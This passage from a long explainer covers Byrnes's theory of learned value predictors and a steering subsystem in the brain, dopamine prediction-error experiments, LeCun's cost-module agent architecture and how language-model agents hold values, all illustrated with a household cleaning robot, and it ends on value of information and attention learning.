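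Fear works in much the same way, since people who are afraid of ladders stay off them. Byrnes takes an example from the psychiatrist David Burns, who as a schoolboy wanted to join a stage crew but was afraid of heights. His drama teacher told him to stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. Burns was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly stopped, and afterwards he loved climbing ladders.

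In Byrnes's interpretation, the view from the ladder hardly changed, so the predictor kept outputting fear and the loop kept confirming it. Eventually a built-in circuit that limits long, draining states of alarm overrode the predictor and calmed the body. The override produced an error, which the loop could not do, and the predictor learned from it to output calm in that situation. Byrnes suspects that Burns needed a few seconds of calm on the ladder, and that the lesson might not have lasted if he had climbed off the instant his fear stopped. That would be worth testing. The story alone is weak evidence for this interpretation because it fits any theory in which fear fades during safe exposure.

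Byrnes's circuit also forecasts a different quantity from the textbook value function, which adds up all future rewards. Suppose the robot will charge for a reward of 2 and then finish the table for 5. Without discounting, the textbook value in the hallway is 7, while a predictor of the next override would output 2. Byrnes thinks the brain is closer to forecasting the next override, though he doesn't hold this view strongly. He observes that 40 seconds of pain from a stubbed toe doesn't seem twice as bad as 20. If he is right, Keramati and Gutkin's proof that a discounting agent stays near its set points doesn't apply directly to brains, because the proof depends on summing future rewards.

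### Long plans, oscillations and interruptions

Textbook TD learning carries value back only one step per pass, so it is very slow over long plans. If the robot's four-minute drive has 800 steps of 0.3 seconds, the start of the drive gains no value until trip 800 and, with a learning rate of 0.5, reaches half its final value on trip 1,599. Byrnes points out that, by the same reasoning, a person would need to have taken about ten million holidays before they could plan one a month ahead.

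He answers that some concepts stay active throughout a plan. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active both on the bus to the restaurant and at the first bite, so a lesson learned at the first bite also applies on the bus. The robot could have a context signal for "heading for the dock" that stays on for the whole drive. If its forecast depended only on that signal, the first override would raise the forecast from 0 to 1 at every point on the route, including the hallway. The next two trips would raise it to 1.5 and then 1.75 along the whole route.

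This moves much of the difficulty to the world model, which must already have learned the concept and must turn it off at the right time. If "heading for the dock" stays on while the robot drives towards a locked door, the forecast will stay high.

Animals seem to learn both step by step and through an internal model. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) recorded dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal one another, in rats foraging through a changing maze. As the rats ran towards a reward, dopamine rose in proportion to the value of each location. Some of those values spread gradually back along the paths the rats had taken, as in TD learning. Others changed throughout the maze, apparently by inference from the rats' model of it. Byrnes thinks step-by-step learning is rare in animals. However, *A gradual temporal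 shift of dopamine responses...* (Amo, Matias and colleagues, 2022) observed the dopamine response of mice shifting gradually earlier, which previous experiments had failed to find.

A predictor trained on its own output might also oscillate. One critic noted that if the predictor looks 0.3 seconds ahead, any signal that repeats every 0.3 seconds matches its own later value perfectly, so defer-to-predictor mode would never correct it. Byrnes accepts this but replies that the predictor has no way to start such a cycle. It calculates its output from the context, so a constant context gives a constant output unless the connections change, and they change too slowly to cause rapid swings.

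The critic objected that real neurons can fire rhythmically on constant input, and that slow changes in connections are hard to reconcile with learning from a single bad experience. Byrnes answers that a single experience can last several seconds and that memory can replay it afterwards. He adds that slow learning doesn't imply slow reactions, because someone who took years to learn to flinch can still flinch instantly. This is a good reply for a predictor that simply converts context into output, but it is less conclusive for a circuit of real neurons. Byrnes has reasoned through his circuit but hasn't simulated it.

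Training each forecast on the next one also causes trouble when someone's thoughts jump to a new subject. Suppose Byrnes is doing mathematics homework and wonders whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation. A fifth of a second later, his phone reminds him of an appointment. Ordinary TD learning would move the value of taking the square root towards the value of the appointment, although the two are unrelated.

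Byrnes suggests that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero at such moments. He proposes that an attention-grabbing event does this by making certain cells in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, pause. This would also let people leave a plan half finished and come back to it with its value intact. Both suggestions are hypotheses, and neither explains how the brain would tell interruptions from consequences. If the robot knocks over a vase, the crash is as sudden as a phone alarm, but the robot should learn from it.

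### Dopamine as a prediction error

Byrnes also hypothesises that the brain contains many long-term predictors, mostly in and around the striatum. One would forecast valence, and others would forecast bodily reactions such as goosebumps or the release of stress hormones. Dopamine neurons would carry the training signals. He admits he has no very solid evidence for the full arrangement, but the idea that dopamine trains forecasts of reward has a long experimental history.

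Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the idea of learning from prediction errors to experiments by the psychologist Leon Kamin in the 1960s. Kamin trained rats until a cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a new cue alongside the first. The rats learned nothing about the new cue, even though the outcome always followed it. This effect, called blocking, suggests that animals learn when an outcome surprises them and not merely when two events occur together.

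In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that the firing of many dopamine neurons in macaques resembles the TD error. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons they recorded fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one. The same neurons didn't react to a fully expected reward and fired less when an expected reward didn't arrive. The trained robot's errors follow the same pattern, with +2 on being set down in the hallway, 0 on charging and −2 at an unplugged dock. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a closer match in a multi-step task, where the size of the monkeys' dopamine responses tracked the TD error.

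Recordings alone cannot show that dopamine causes learning, so in 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues repeated Kamin's procedure in rats while using light to activate their dopamine neurons. The rats learned about the new cue, as expected if the burst of dopamine acted as a prediction error.

Campbell and colleagues looked for the part of the brain that does the subtraction. They gave mice an odour and then, in place of a real reward, a pulse of light that released dopamine in part of the striatum. Some neurons there gradually began to fire in response to the odour, much as they should if they carry a value forecast. When the researchers activated neurons of this type directly in untrained mice, dopamine neurons fired at the start of the stimulation and stopped firing at the end. The dopamine neurons were responding to the change in the forecast, V(next) − V(now).

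The artificial reward had only small effects. Responses to the odour were about 5 per cent as large as the response to unexpected water. But a test with real water supported the same conclusion. When Campbell and colleagues used a drug to silence this part of the striatum, the response to expected water increased sharply, but the response to unexpected water did not.

The results fit Byrnes's proposed loop between the striatum and dopamine neurons, but they also fit ordinary TD learning. They also make long plans harder to explain. Campbell and colleagues estimate a discount factor of about 0.53 per second, which would make a sweater 30 seconds away worth almost nothing. They cite another estimate of about 0.9, which would leave roughly 4 per cent of its value. Byrnes leaves discounting out of his simple version of the circuit.

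### The challenge from learning backwards

Dopamine may help to train the world model as well as the value function. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats were learning which events follow which cues. The rats came to associate the cues with the later events, but the cues gained no value of their own, so the dopamine signal did not look like an error about value.

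A more radical challenge comes from researchers who think that animals learn by looking back from a reward to find its cause. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that an animal learns how often a cue came before a reward, and then works out how often a reward will follow the cue. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, does the conversion:

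p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Jeong and colleagues propose that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. They ran eleven tests for which this theory and the prediction-error theory predicted different results. In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, about every 12 seconds. If dopamine signalled prediction errors, the response should have been strongest at first and then weakened slightly as the mice came to expect sugar. The response grew instead, even though the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop.

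The robot's learning rate was 0.5 regardless of how much time passed between trips. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that mice learned more from each trial when rewards were further apart. They taught thirsty mice that a short tone preceded sugar water, leaving about one minute between trials for one group and ten minutes for another. The one-minute group needed 94 trials on average before they began licking at the tone, and the ten-minute group needed about nine, so the total training time was nearly the same. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the one-minute group and 3.6 in the ten-minute group.

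Mice given only six trials a day, one minute apart, still learned slowly, so neither fullness from sugar water nor extra nights to absorb each lesson explained the difference. When Burke and colleagues gave a reward after only half the tones, which doubled the time between rewards, the mice needed about half as many rewards to learn. The pattern did not hold with an hour between trials, where it predicted learning after 1.3 trials but the mice took 3.6.

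The retrospective theory predicts this pattern because it updates the link between cue and reward only when a reward arrives. Each reward must count for more when rewards are rare, so that all the theory's estimates cover the same stretch of the past. Standard TD models have no such rule. When Burke and colleagues added one, the fit improved, but the model still took more total time to learn when the trials were further apart.

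They also found that dopamine began to dip at missing rewards only after about 107 omissions, long after the response to the tone had appeared. In a standard TD model, the dip and the response to the tone should develop together, because once the tone has a positive value, a missing reward is worse than predicted.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) report opposing evidence in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that water followed an odour 75 per cent of the time, then gave them extra water between those trials. For some mice the extra water came without warning, and for others a new odour signalled it. The original odour came before the same share of all rewards in both groups, so a simple retrospective measure would be the same for both. But only the mice that got water without warning licked less at the original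 odour, and their dopamine response to it also fell more.

TD learning can explain the difference if the mice also forecast reward during the gaps between trials. Unannounced water raises that forecast, so the original odour adds less to it. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the retrospective theory by suggesting that the mice may have treated both odours as the same kind of cue. If so, every reward in the announced group still followed a familiar type of cue, which would protect the original association. That could be right, but it adds an assumption that needs its own test.

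Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the TD account substantially or to abandon it. Current evidence strongly supports the claim that many dopamine neurons respond to rewards much as a prediction error would, but it gives much less support to the claim that the brain runs textbook TD learning. TD learning is useful to engineers whether or not the brain uses it, and has trained programs to play backgammon and chess at master level.

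Burke and colleagues' results in mice matter more for Byrnes's theory of the brain, though he allows that dopamine might carry a signal closely related to the one he describes. When the context is constant, his circuit learns only at overrides, much as the retrospective theory updates its associations only at rewards. But nothing in the circuit makes it learn ten times as much from an override after a wait ten times as long, so it would need another mechanism to match the mouse results.

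## How fixed drives judge a learned model of the world

So far, the robot's drives have had inputs that are easy to obtain. A gauge measures the robot's charge, and a single wire can carry the reading to whatever computes the reward. The designer set a reward of 5 for a finished table, but no gauge measures whether the table is clean. The robot has to recognise a finished table from camera images, using a world model that starts out empty.

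Suppose the world model is a neural network with 1,000 internal units. After a month in the kitchen, some pattern across those units will become active whenever the robot sees or imagines a clean table. If the designer trained the same network again from a different random start, a different pattern would probably represent the clean table. A designer who writes the reward rule before training therefore can't specify which units it should respond to. Genes have the same limitation. They can wire in a reaction to sugar on the tongue, but not to whichever neurons later come to represent birthday cake or a particular friend.

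Byrnes calls this the interface problem. He and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have each sketched a complete agent in which fixed drives judge a learned model, and they deal with the problem differently.

### Reducing a thought to a scorecard

Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part "learns from scratch", meaning its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. His essay *Two subsystems*, revised in January 2026, assigns more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume to a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. He compares its contents to the specific rules in a tax program, such as which forms Californians have to attach. One rule might make an undernourished animal feel hungry, reward its cortex for getting food, and reduce its fertility and sensitivity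 to pain.

The learning subsystem contains the world model and produces thoughts, which may be plans, memories or tunes. It also contains perhaps hundreds or thousands of predictors like those in Byrnes's account of learned forecasts. Each predictor can draw on any activity in the world model to forecast one fixed signal in the steering subsystem, such as a sweet taste or goosebumps. Byrnes calls the full set of forecasts a scorecard. Because the scorecard always has the same entries in the same places, genetically specified circuits can read it, even though the thoughts themselves are vast patterns of activity that differ from person to person.

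Suppose the robot worked this way, with two entries on its scorecard. The first is a general guess, learned from past verdicts, at how good the thought is. The second is a forecast of whether current will soon flow into the battery. In its first weeks the robot was nearly always well charged, so it learned that trips to the dock waste time. Its general guess for them is therefore −1. The steering rule starts with the general guess. If the charge is below 15 per cent, the rule adds four times the charging forecast.

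| Thought | General guess | Charging forecast | Verdict at 12% charge | Verdict at 90% charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the table | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Drive to the dock | −1 | 0.9 | 2.6 | −1 |

When the robot's battery is at 12 per cent, the thought of finishing the table comes up first and gets a 2, so it stays active and the robot keeps wiping. Then the thought of driving to the dock comes up, gets 2.6 and replaces it. At 90 per cent, the thought of driving to the dock gets −1 with the same scorecard, and the robot goes back to the table. The steering rule contains nothing specific to docks or kitchens.

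The charging forecast comes from experience. The first time the robot rolled onto the dock, the unexpected current strengthened the predictor's connections from whatever units had just been active, so nobody had to find those units. Byrnes gives the example of someone tasting prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, for the first time. The person may have said beforehand that it would be delicious, but the predictors forecast only a mild reaction until taste circuits in the brainstem corrected them.

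In Byrnes's account, brains compare some options in parallel while a thought is forming, but they compare whole plans one after another. The thoughts of going to the gym and going to the café would need the same neurons in different patterns, so a person can't fully think both at once. He cites hippocampal recordings from rats at a fork in a maze, which indicate that the rats imagine one route and then the other.

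One reader of Byrnes's essays pointed out that vividly imagining a slice of cake activates the idea of eating it much more strongly than looking up a cash machine does, even if the cash is for eggs and the eggs are for the cake. Yet the trip to the cash machine is more likely to end in cake. Byrnes replied that people can tell a workable plan from a daydream, so the cortex must contain some signal that separates them, and the predictors would learn to use it early in life. Daydreams would keep a little value because they sometimes lead to plans. He has since rewritten his account to avoid specifying the signal. The scorecard can therefore be accurate only if the world model marks how real a thought is.

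### Why both parts need senses

A fixed evaluator also needs its own sensory input. In mammals, visual information goes to the visual cortex, which learns, and separately to the superior colliculus in the brainstem, which is part of Byrnes's steering subsystem. Taste information goes to both the cortex and the medulla. Byrnes says he would deliberately build two sensory systems into a machine, and he disagrees with the neuroscientist David Linden, who has cited this duplication as an example of clumsy design by evolution.

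His example is a mouse that sees a dark shape expanding overhead, which often means a diving bird. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and directly triggers running away. The visual cortex might also come to represent expanding dark shapes, but the genes couldn't specify in advance which neurons would do it, and a mouse that had to learn the danger from experience might not survive its first encounter. The learned system, by contrast, can recognize things evolution had no way to anticipate, such as the smell of one particular tree.

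An engineer could give the robot a downward-facing sensor that cuts the motors at the top of the stairs. The sensor would protect the robot on its first day, when its world model is still useless. A predictor could also learn from the sensor's signal, so that after a few stops the robot would turn away as soon as the stairs came into view.

A predictor can find the units that represent the dock only because a fixed sensor detects the charging current. The robot has no fixed sensor for a clean table, so its designer would have to add one, such as a dirt detector in the cloth or a button for the owner to press. Friendship is even harder to detect with a fixed sensor. Byrnes cites evidence that the human brainstem draws newborns' attention to faces and speech. Social drives may start there, but he considers how they work an open research problem.

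### The salt experiment

The robot headed for the dock because a second entry on its scorecard outweighed the negative value it had learned for the trip. Experiments on rats suggest that animals also need more than a single learned value.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) studied rats that had never lacked salt. A lever came out of the cage wall with a sound and retracted eight seconds later, just as a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to avoid the lever, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with two chemicals that create the sensation of severe salt deprivation. The next time the lever came out, without any salt water, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it.

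Ordinary temporal-difference learning can't produce this switch. Suppose the lever has a learned value of −5 and salt is worth +5 to a deprived rat. With a learning rate of 0.5, the lever's value would rise to 0 after the first taste of salt and to 2.5 after the second. Before the first taste, it would still be −5, so the rat should have stayed away. Treating the rat's internal state as part of its situation, as Keramati and Gutkin's model does, doesn't help, because the rat had never been in the deprived state and had learned no values for it.

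Earlier work had found the same kind of switch with flavours. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had learned to associate a bitter or sour taste with salt. When they were later short of sodium, they sought out the bitter or sour liquid even without the salt, although they had never tasted salt while short of sodium.

Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, explains the result with the scorecard. Both before and after the injection, the lever produces a forecast that bad things are coming and a forecast that salt is coming. Only the steering subsystem's response changes, because it has a built-in rule that salt is good for an animal that lacks it. This rule overrides the general forecast of bad things. Salt deficiency can kill, so it would make sense for animals to be born with such a rule.

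A second experiment seems to contradict the first. Dickinson and Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain no longer delivering anything. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. Rats can apparently work out that salt is good when they lack it, but have to learn from experience that sugar water is good when they are thirsty.

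Byrnes thinks timing may explain the difference. The salt spray came the moment the lever retracted, whereas a rat that pressed the lever for water still had to walk to the dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that forecasts of specific sensations fade to almost nothing when a few seconds or a distraction separates the thought from the outcome, while the general guess extends over long plans. On this account, the thirsty rat's steering subsystem had the rule that drinking is good, and its world model had the expectation of a drink, but the steering subsystem never received that expectation.

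An accidental finding in Balleine's first study supports Byrnes. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing the food lever when they were full, but didn't then enter the dispenser. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when they were hungry, but often entered the dispenser. The rats' current need immediately affected whether they opened the flap, the last step before the food, but not how they pressed the lever. The smell of food behind the flap could have caused this, but a more systematic experiment in 1995 confirmed that experience in the new state mattered more for distant consequences than for immediate ones. The robot's dock is four minutes away, so its charging forecast would need to extend much further ahead than the forecast Byrnes attributes to a rat.

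### A value for each need

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, offer a simpler explanation of the salt result. In their model, the animal uses ordinary temporal-difference learning to learn a separate value for each kind of reward, then adds the values together using its current needs as weights:

V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …

Here x is the situation, Vᵢ is the learned forecast for reward type i, and the weight mᵢ is the current strength of the matching drive. Suppose the robot has learned a charge value of 4 for its dock and a fluid value of 3 for the cupboard that holds the cleaning fluid. With both weights at 1, the robot goes to the dock. Once the battery is nearly full and the weight on charge drops to 0.2, the dock is worth 0.8 and the robot goes to the cupboard, without relearning anything. If the weight on salt is negative for a well-fed rat and positive for a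 deprived one, the lever's value changes sign as soon as the rat becomes deprived. If the weights never change, the model gives the same values as ordinary temporal-difference learning.

The model predicts that some dopamine neurons should respond more to one type of reward than to another. Millidge and colleagues found only one published experiment that could test this, and reanalysed its recordings of 19 neurons from a single monkey. Some neurons responded most to pictures that predicted banana and others to pictures that predicted juice. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and they present the test as preliminary.

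The thirsty rats are a problem for the simplest version of the model. Under that version, they should have learned a water value for the lever while they were hungry, and thirst should have raised that value's weight at once. Byrnes's account handles both experiments, but with an extra assumption about how quickly forecasts fade.

Planning is another possible explanation, since a rat that could imagine the taste of salt could judge it by its current need for salt. Millidge and colleagues doubt that animals need such a complex mechanism, because fruit flies adjust their behaviour to their needs without a cortex.

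Dopamine studies give some support to each side. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, let rats eat until they were full and found that their dopamine response to a food cue fell quickly, even though the rats had not experienced the cue and the food together since becoming full. Some learned signals therefore follow current needs without retraining. However, *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, did not affect the animals' appetite for salt, although it did affect how much water they drank. Salt may be a special case, so it would be risky to base a general theory of motivation on it.

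### LeCun's cost module

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposes an agent with six modules. In the robot, the perception module would estimate the current state from the camera image and gauge readings. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as finishing the table, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. The cost module rates the agent's discomfort in each state with a number, which LeCun calls energy, and the agent tries to keep this number low. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

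The cost C of a state s is the sum of two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost, IC, is fixed. LeCun suggests that a robot's intrinsic cost might include terms for low battery, excessive force and dangerous heat, as well as social terms, such as one that lowers the cost when nearby people are happy. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason like animals and humans* adds violations of hard-coded rules of behaviour. The second part, the trainable critic, TC, learns to predict later intrinsic cost from a past state. It retrieves the state and the later cost from memory, then adjusts itself to reduce the squared difference between that cost and its prediction. Each part is a weighted sum of simpler terms, and the configurator can change the weights to give the agent a subgoal.

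Suppose the robot has an intrinsic cost of 0.1 for every minute the table is dirty and a one-time cost of 20 if its battery goes flat, and that it can simulate ten minutes ahead. LeCun generally adds up the whole cost at every step, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if the critic scores only the last state.

| Plan | Intrinsic cost, minutes 1–10 | Critic's forecast from minute 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
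| Finish the table | 0.9 | 20 | 20.9 |
| Drive to the dock | 1.0 | 5.9 | 6.9 |

If the robot planned using only intrinsic cost, it would finish the table, because the battery goes flat at minute 12, just after the simulation ends. The critic makes up for this short horizon because it has learned to predict that a robot with 2 per cent of its charge left and a four-minute drive ahead will soon incur a large cost.

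The actor then looks for a plan with a lower total cost. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the actor can calculate how a small change in an action, such as a wheel's speed, would change that cost. It makes the change that lowers the cost, runs the simulation again and repeats. The choice between the table and the dock can't be adjusted gradually, so the actor would have to search through the alternatives. Once it has chosen a plan, it carries out only the first action or two, then observes again and replans. Control engineers have used this procedure, called model-predictive control, for decades.

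Planning this way takes a lot of computation, so LeCun also has the agent train a fast policy to imitate the plans. Once the robot has learned the route to the dock, it can drive there without using the world model or the cost module.

LeCun's agent always adds a fixed cost to the critic's learned forecast, so it could pass the salt test or fail it. If the fixed cost included a rule that salt is good for a salt-deprived animal, the world model would predict a salty taste after the lever, and the rule would give that taste a low cost, say −8. The critic would still forecast a cost of +5 from its earlier experience. The total is −3, so the agent would approach the lever. With a weak enough rule or a high enough forecast, it would stay away. Byrnes's steering subsystem, by contrast, can ignore the learned guess completely.

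The interface problem is also harder for LeCun's agent. His preferred world model, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns images into learned summaries and predicts the next summary rather than every pixel of the next image, so it can ignore unpredictable details like leaves moving in the wind. This is a sensible use of limited computing power, but the fixed intrinsic cost has to take those summaries as input, and nobody can say in advance how they will represent a happy person. LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must never learn, to stop the agent's behaviour from drifting. But if the summaries keep changing, a fixed cost function will gradually come to measure something else.

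LeCun's paper doesn't say how to build the social terms of the intrinsic cost, so Byrnes guessed at a method in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. People would rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful, and engineers would train a network on the ratings, freeze it and put it inside the intrinsic cost. A commenter objected that the cost module would receive the agent's internal summaries, not raw video. Byrnes answered that this could make the rating harder. If someone is physically comfortable but distressed, the right score depends on which of the two facts the agent is representing, and a person can't easily tell that from the numbers in the summary.

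Another commenter suggested training separate networks to translate the summaries into text, and having the world model change slowly enough for everything connected to it to adapt. Slower changes would help, but the model would lose some of the learning that makes it useful. Byrnes's scorecard doesn't need a frozen model, because the predictors keep learning as the model changes. But fixed sensors have to train those predictors, and neither Byrnes nor LeCun has a sensor for joy.

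### What engineers have built

LeCun described his paper as a vision and expected it to take many years to work out. He called the configurator the most mysterious part, because he couldn't say how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. He has since left Meta. The introduction to LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

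Engineers have built working versions of the world model and the planner. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and a version for controlling robots then trained on less than 62 hours of robot video. To make a robot arm move an object, someone gives the system a picture of the desired result. The system predicts the summaries that various actions would lead to and chooses actions whose predicted summary is close to that of the picture.

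This closely resembles LeCun's planning loop, with a measure of distance in place of the cost module. It avoids the interface problem because the goal passes through the same encoder as the observations, so nobody has to know what the numbers mean. But the arm has no drives, so someone has to choose a goal picture for each task, and it is hard to think of one that would make the household robot keep its battery charged while it cleans.

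*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) uses a world model that isn't a JEPA. Its agents practise inside the model's predictions, where one actor and critic learn to explore using an intrinsic reward and another pair learn the task. The task reward in these imagined episodes is also a prediction, which the agent learns from the rewards it receives in the environment. This prediction acts as a scorecard with one entry. The training errors of the actors and critics don't alter the shared world model, so what the critics find useful doesn't shape it. The designers still have to supply a true task reward during training, just as the household robot would need its dirt detector.

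### How well the brain evidence holds up

Both designs borrow from the brain, but they map their components to it differently. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost, which must never learn, to the amygdala, while Byrnes puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem. LeCun suggests that the critic corresponds to part of the prefrontal cortex, and Byrnes places his main value predictor in the striatum. These disagreements matter if someone cites the brain as evidence that a design will work, but an engineer can otherwise ignore them, since a design may work whether or not it resembles a brain.

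The evidence for some hardwired drives is good. Millidge and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulating particular neurons in the hypothalamus made animals drink within seconds, even when they had already drunk their fill. The salt experiments also suggest that rats are born with a preference for salt that appears the first time they need it.

It is much harder to show that the rest of the brain learns from scratch. Byrnes points to the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the learning cortex and striatum. It makes up 87 per cent of brain volume in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees and 77 per cent in certain parrots, but only 45 per cent in crocodiles and 22 per cent in frogs. These figures suggest that flexible behaviour needs a large telencephalon, but they would be the same if the telencephalon had a great deal of innate structure.

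If a certain patch of cortex always ended up representing faces, genes could connect a drive to that patch without a scorecard for faces. They still couldn't do this for debt or soy sauce, which are too recent for such a connection to have evolved. So the interface problem would remain even if Byrnes is wrong that the whole cortex starts out blank, but it would be smaller.

Byrnes's division of the brain into learning and steering systems resembles the triune brain, a theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. It held that evolution had added a limbic system and then a neocortex on top of a reptilian brain. Biologists have since rejected it, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had the precursors of all three layers. Byrnes admits the resemblance but does not adopt the theory's evolutionary account. He thinks the two systems have existed side by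 side for more than half a billion years, and points out that fruit flies send smell signals both to a structure that learns and to another that he counts as part of the steering system.

Byrnes rejects the idea that a rational cortex struggles against primitive urges, though some readers may take the theory to mean this. He thinks a hunger striker's wish to eat and wish for freedom both depend on the two subsystems working together, even though the striker might attribute the first to instinct and the second to reason.

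Byrnes acknowledges that much of this is his own hypothesis. The argument for a scorecard is convincing as engineering, because any fixed evaluator needs some stable way to read a changing model. We don't yet know whether brains use this particular scorecard.

### Where language-model agents keep their values

Most of today's language-model agents follow neither design. A developer first trains a large network to predict text, which gives it much knowledge about the world but no settled purpose. In the discussion of LeCun's paper, Byrnes noted that a network at this stage won't reliably answer a question, because it only continues the text. The developer then trains it on examples of good behaviour and on rewards. The rewards may come from people's ratings, from a second network that imitates those ratings, or from automatic checks such as whether a program runs. This training changes the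 same network that makes the predictions.

To act, the trained agent reads its instructions, the history of the task and the latest results, and produces the next piece of text, which may be a command to a tool. It reads the result and continues. No separate part has to calculate how good each option is, and the network that scored the agent's answers during training can be absent. This is closer to LeCun's fast policy, which acts on what it learned from earlier evaluations, than to his planning loop.

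The agent can still weigh its options, for example by writing out the advantages of charging first, but the same network writes the assessment and makes the choice. Developers can add a separate evaluator, such as a program that picks the best of several drafts or a monitor that blocks dangerous commands, but an agent can work for hours without one.

Language gives such agents an unusual way around the interface problem. The words "table", "dock" and "friend" are already connected to whatever patterns the network has learned, so the owner can refer to a friend without finding the units that represent one. Agents that carry out written instructions have disproved LeCun's 2022 claim about large language models that "dynamically specifying a goal in such models is essentially impossible". The owner still needs to check what a word has come to mean in the network, and no fixed sensor corrects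 the network while it works.

If a language model ran the household robot, its battery reading would arrive as text, and the rule about the dock would be a sentence in its instructions. The owner could change the rule in a few seconds. Whether the robot obeyed would depend on how strongly training had taught the network to follow such sentences. The models in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's experiment sometimes ignored targets written in their prompts.

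## How value decides what an agent looks at

Byrnes's scorecard and LeCun's cost module can evaluate only what the world model outputs, and the world model depends on what the robot has seen. The robot has only one camera, so it has to decide where to look before it knows what it will find. Its values can guide that decision, just as they guide the choice between wiping and charging.

### What a look is worth

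Suppose the house now has two docks. The near dock is free with probability 0.5. Driving there gives a reward of 10 if it is free and −4 if it isn't, because the trip wastes charge. The far dock is always free, but the long drive reduces the reward to 4. If the robot chooses without looking, the near dock is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 on average, so it should choose the far dock, which is worth 4.

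If it first points the camera down the hallway, it can use the near dock when that is free and the far dock when it isn't. This is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The look raises the expected payoff by 3, so the robot should accept a cost of up to 3 in time and charge to take it. This gain is the value of information, which the decision analyst Ronald Howard put into a standard form in 1966:

value of information = expected payoff of choosing after the observation − expected payoff of choosing now

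An observation has value only if some possible result would change the agent's choice. Suppose a screen in the hallway randomly sets each of its 10,000 pixels to black or white. Each picture contains 10,000 bits of information, while the state of the near dock is a single bit. But the near dock is still worth 3 and the far dock 4 whatever the picture, so looking at the screen has no value for this decision.

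The rewards matter as much as the uncertainty. If the far dock also gave a reward of 10, the robot would go there in any case, so looking at the near dock would be worth nothing, even though the robot's world model and its uncertainty would be the same as before.

A look can also be worth more when it settles less uncertainty. If the near dock is free with probability p, driving there is worth 14p − 4, which equals the value of the far dock when p is 4/7, or about 0.57. A look is worth 6p below that point and 8(1 − p) above it, so its value peaks at about 3.4 when the robot is indifferent between the docks. The robot is most uncertain about the near dock at p = 0.5, where a look is worth 3.

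A poor view reduces the value of a look, sometimes to zero. If the camera reports the dock's state correctly 80 per cent of the time, the look is worth 1.6. At 55 per cent the look is worth nothing, because going to the near dock is worth only 3.7 even after the camera reports it free.

An agent can also go wrong by evaluating looks one at a time. Suppose a robot can use the near dock only if the hallway door is open and the dock is free, each with an independent probability of 0.5. Looking only at the door is worth nothing, because even if the door is open, the near dock has an expected payoff of 3, less than the 4 the robot can expect without looking. Looking only at the dock is worth nothing for the same reason. Looking at both raises the expected payoff from 4 to 5.5, but a robot that evaluated each look separately would never take the first one.

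### Training the eye with reward

To calculate these values, the robot must know the odds and payoffs and consider whole sequences of looks, which itself takes computing time. It could instead learn where to look by trial and error.

Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, trained a neural network that received images only in glimpses. Each glimpse is sharp in the middle and blurrier further out, like human vision. The network combines each glimpse with its memory of earlier ones and uses the result to choose where to look next. After the last glimpse, it names the object. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no reward for the glimpses themselves.

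Nobody knows in advance which glimpses would have been best, so the network has to experiment. It chooses each location at random around a preferred point, and a policy-gradient rule called REINFORCE then moves that point. For the bell-shaped spread of choices that Mnih and colleagues used, the rule pushes the preferred point by an amount proportional to

(R − b) × (chosen location − preferred point)

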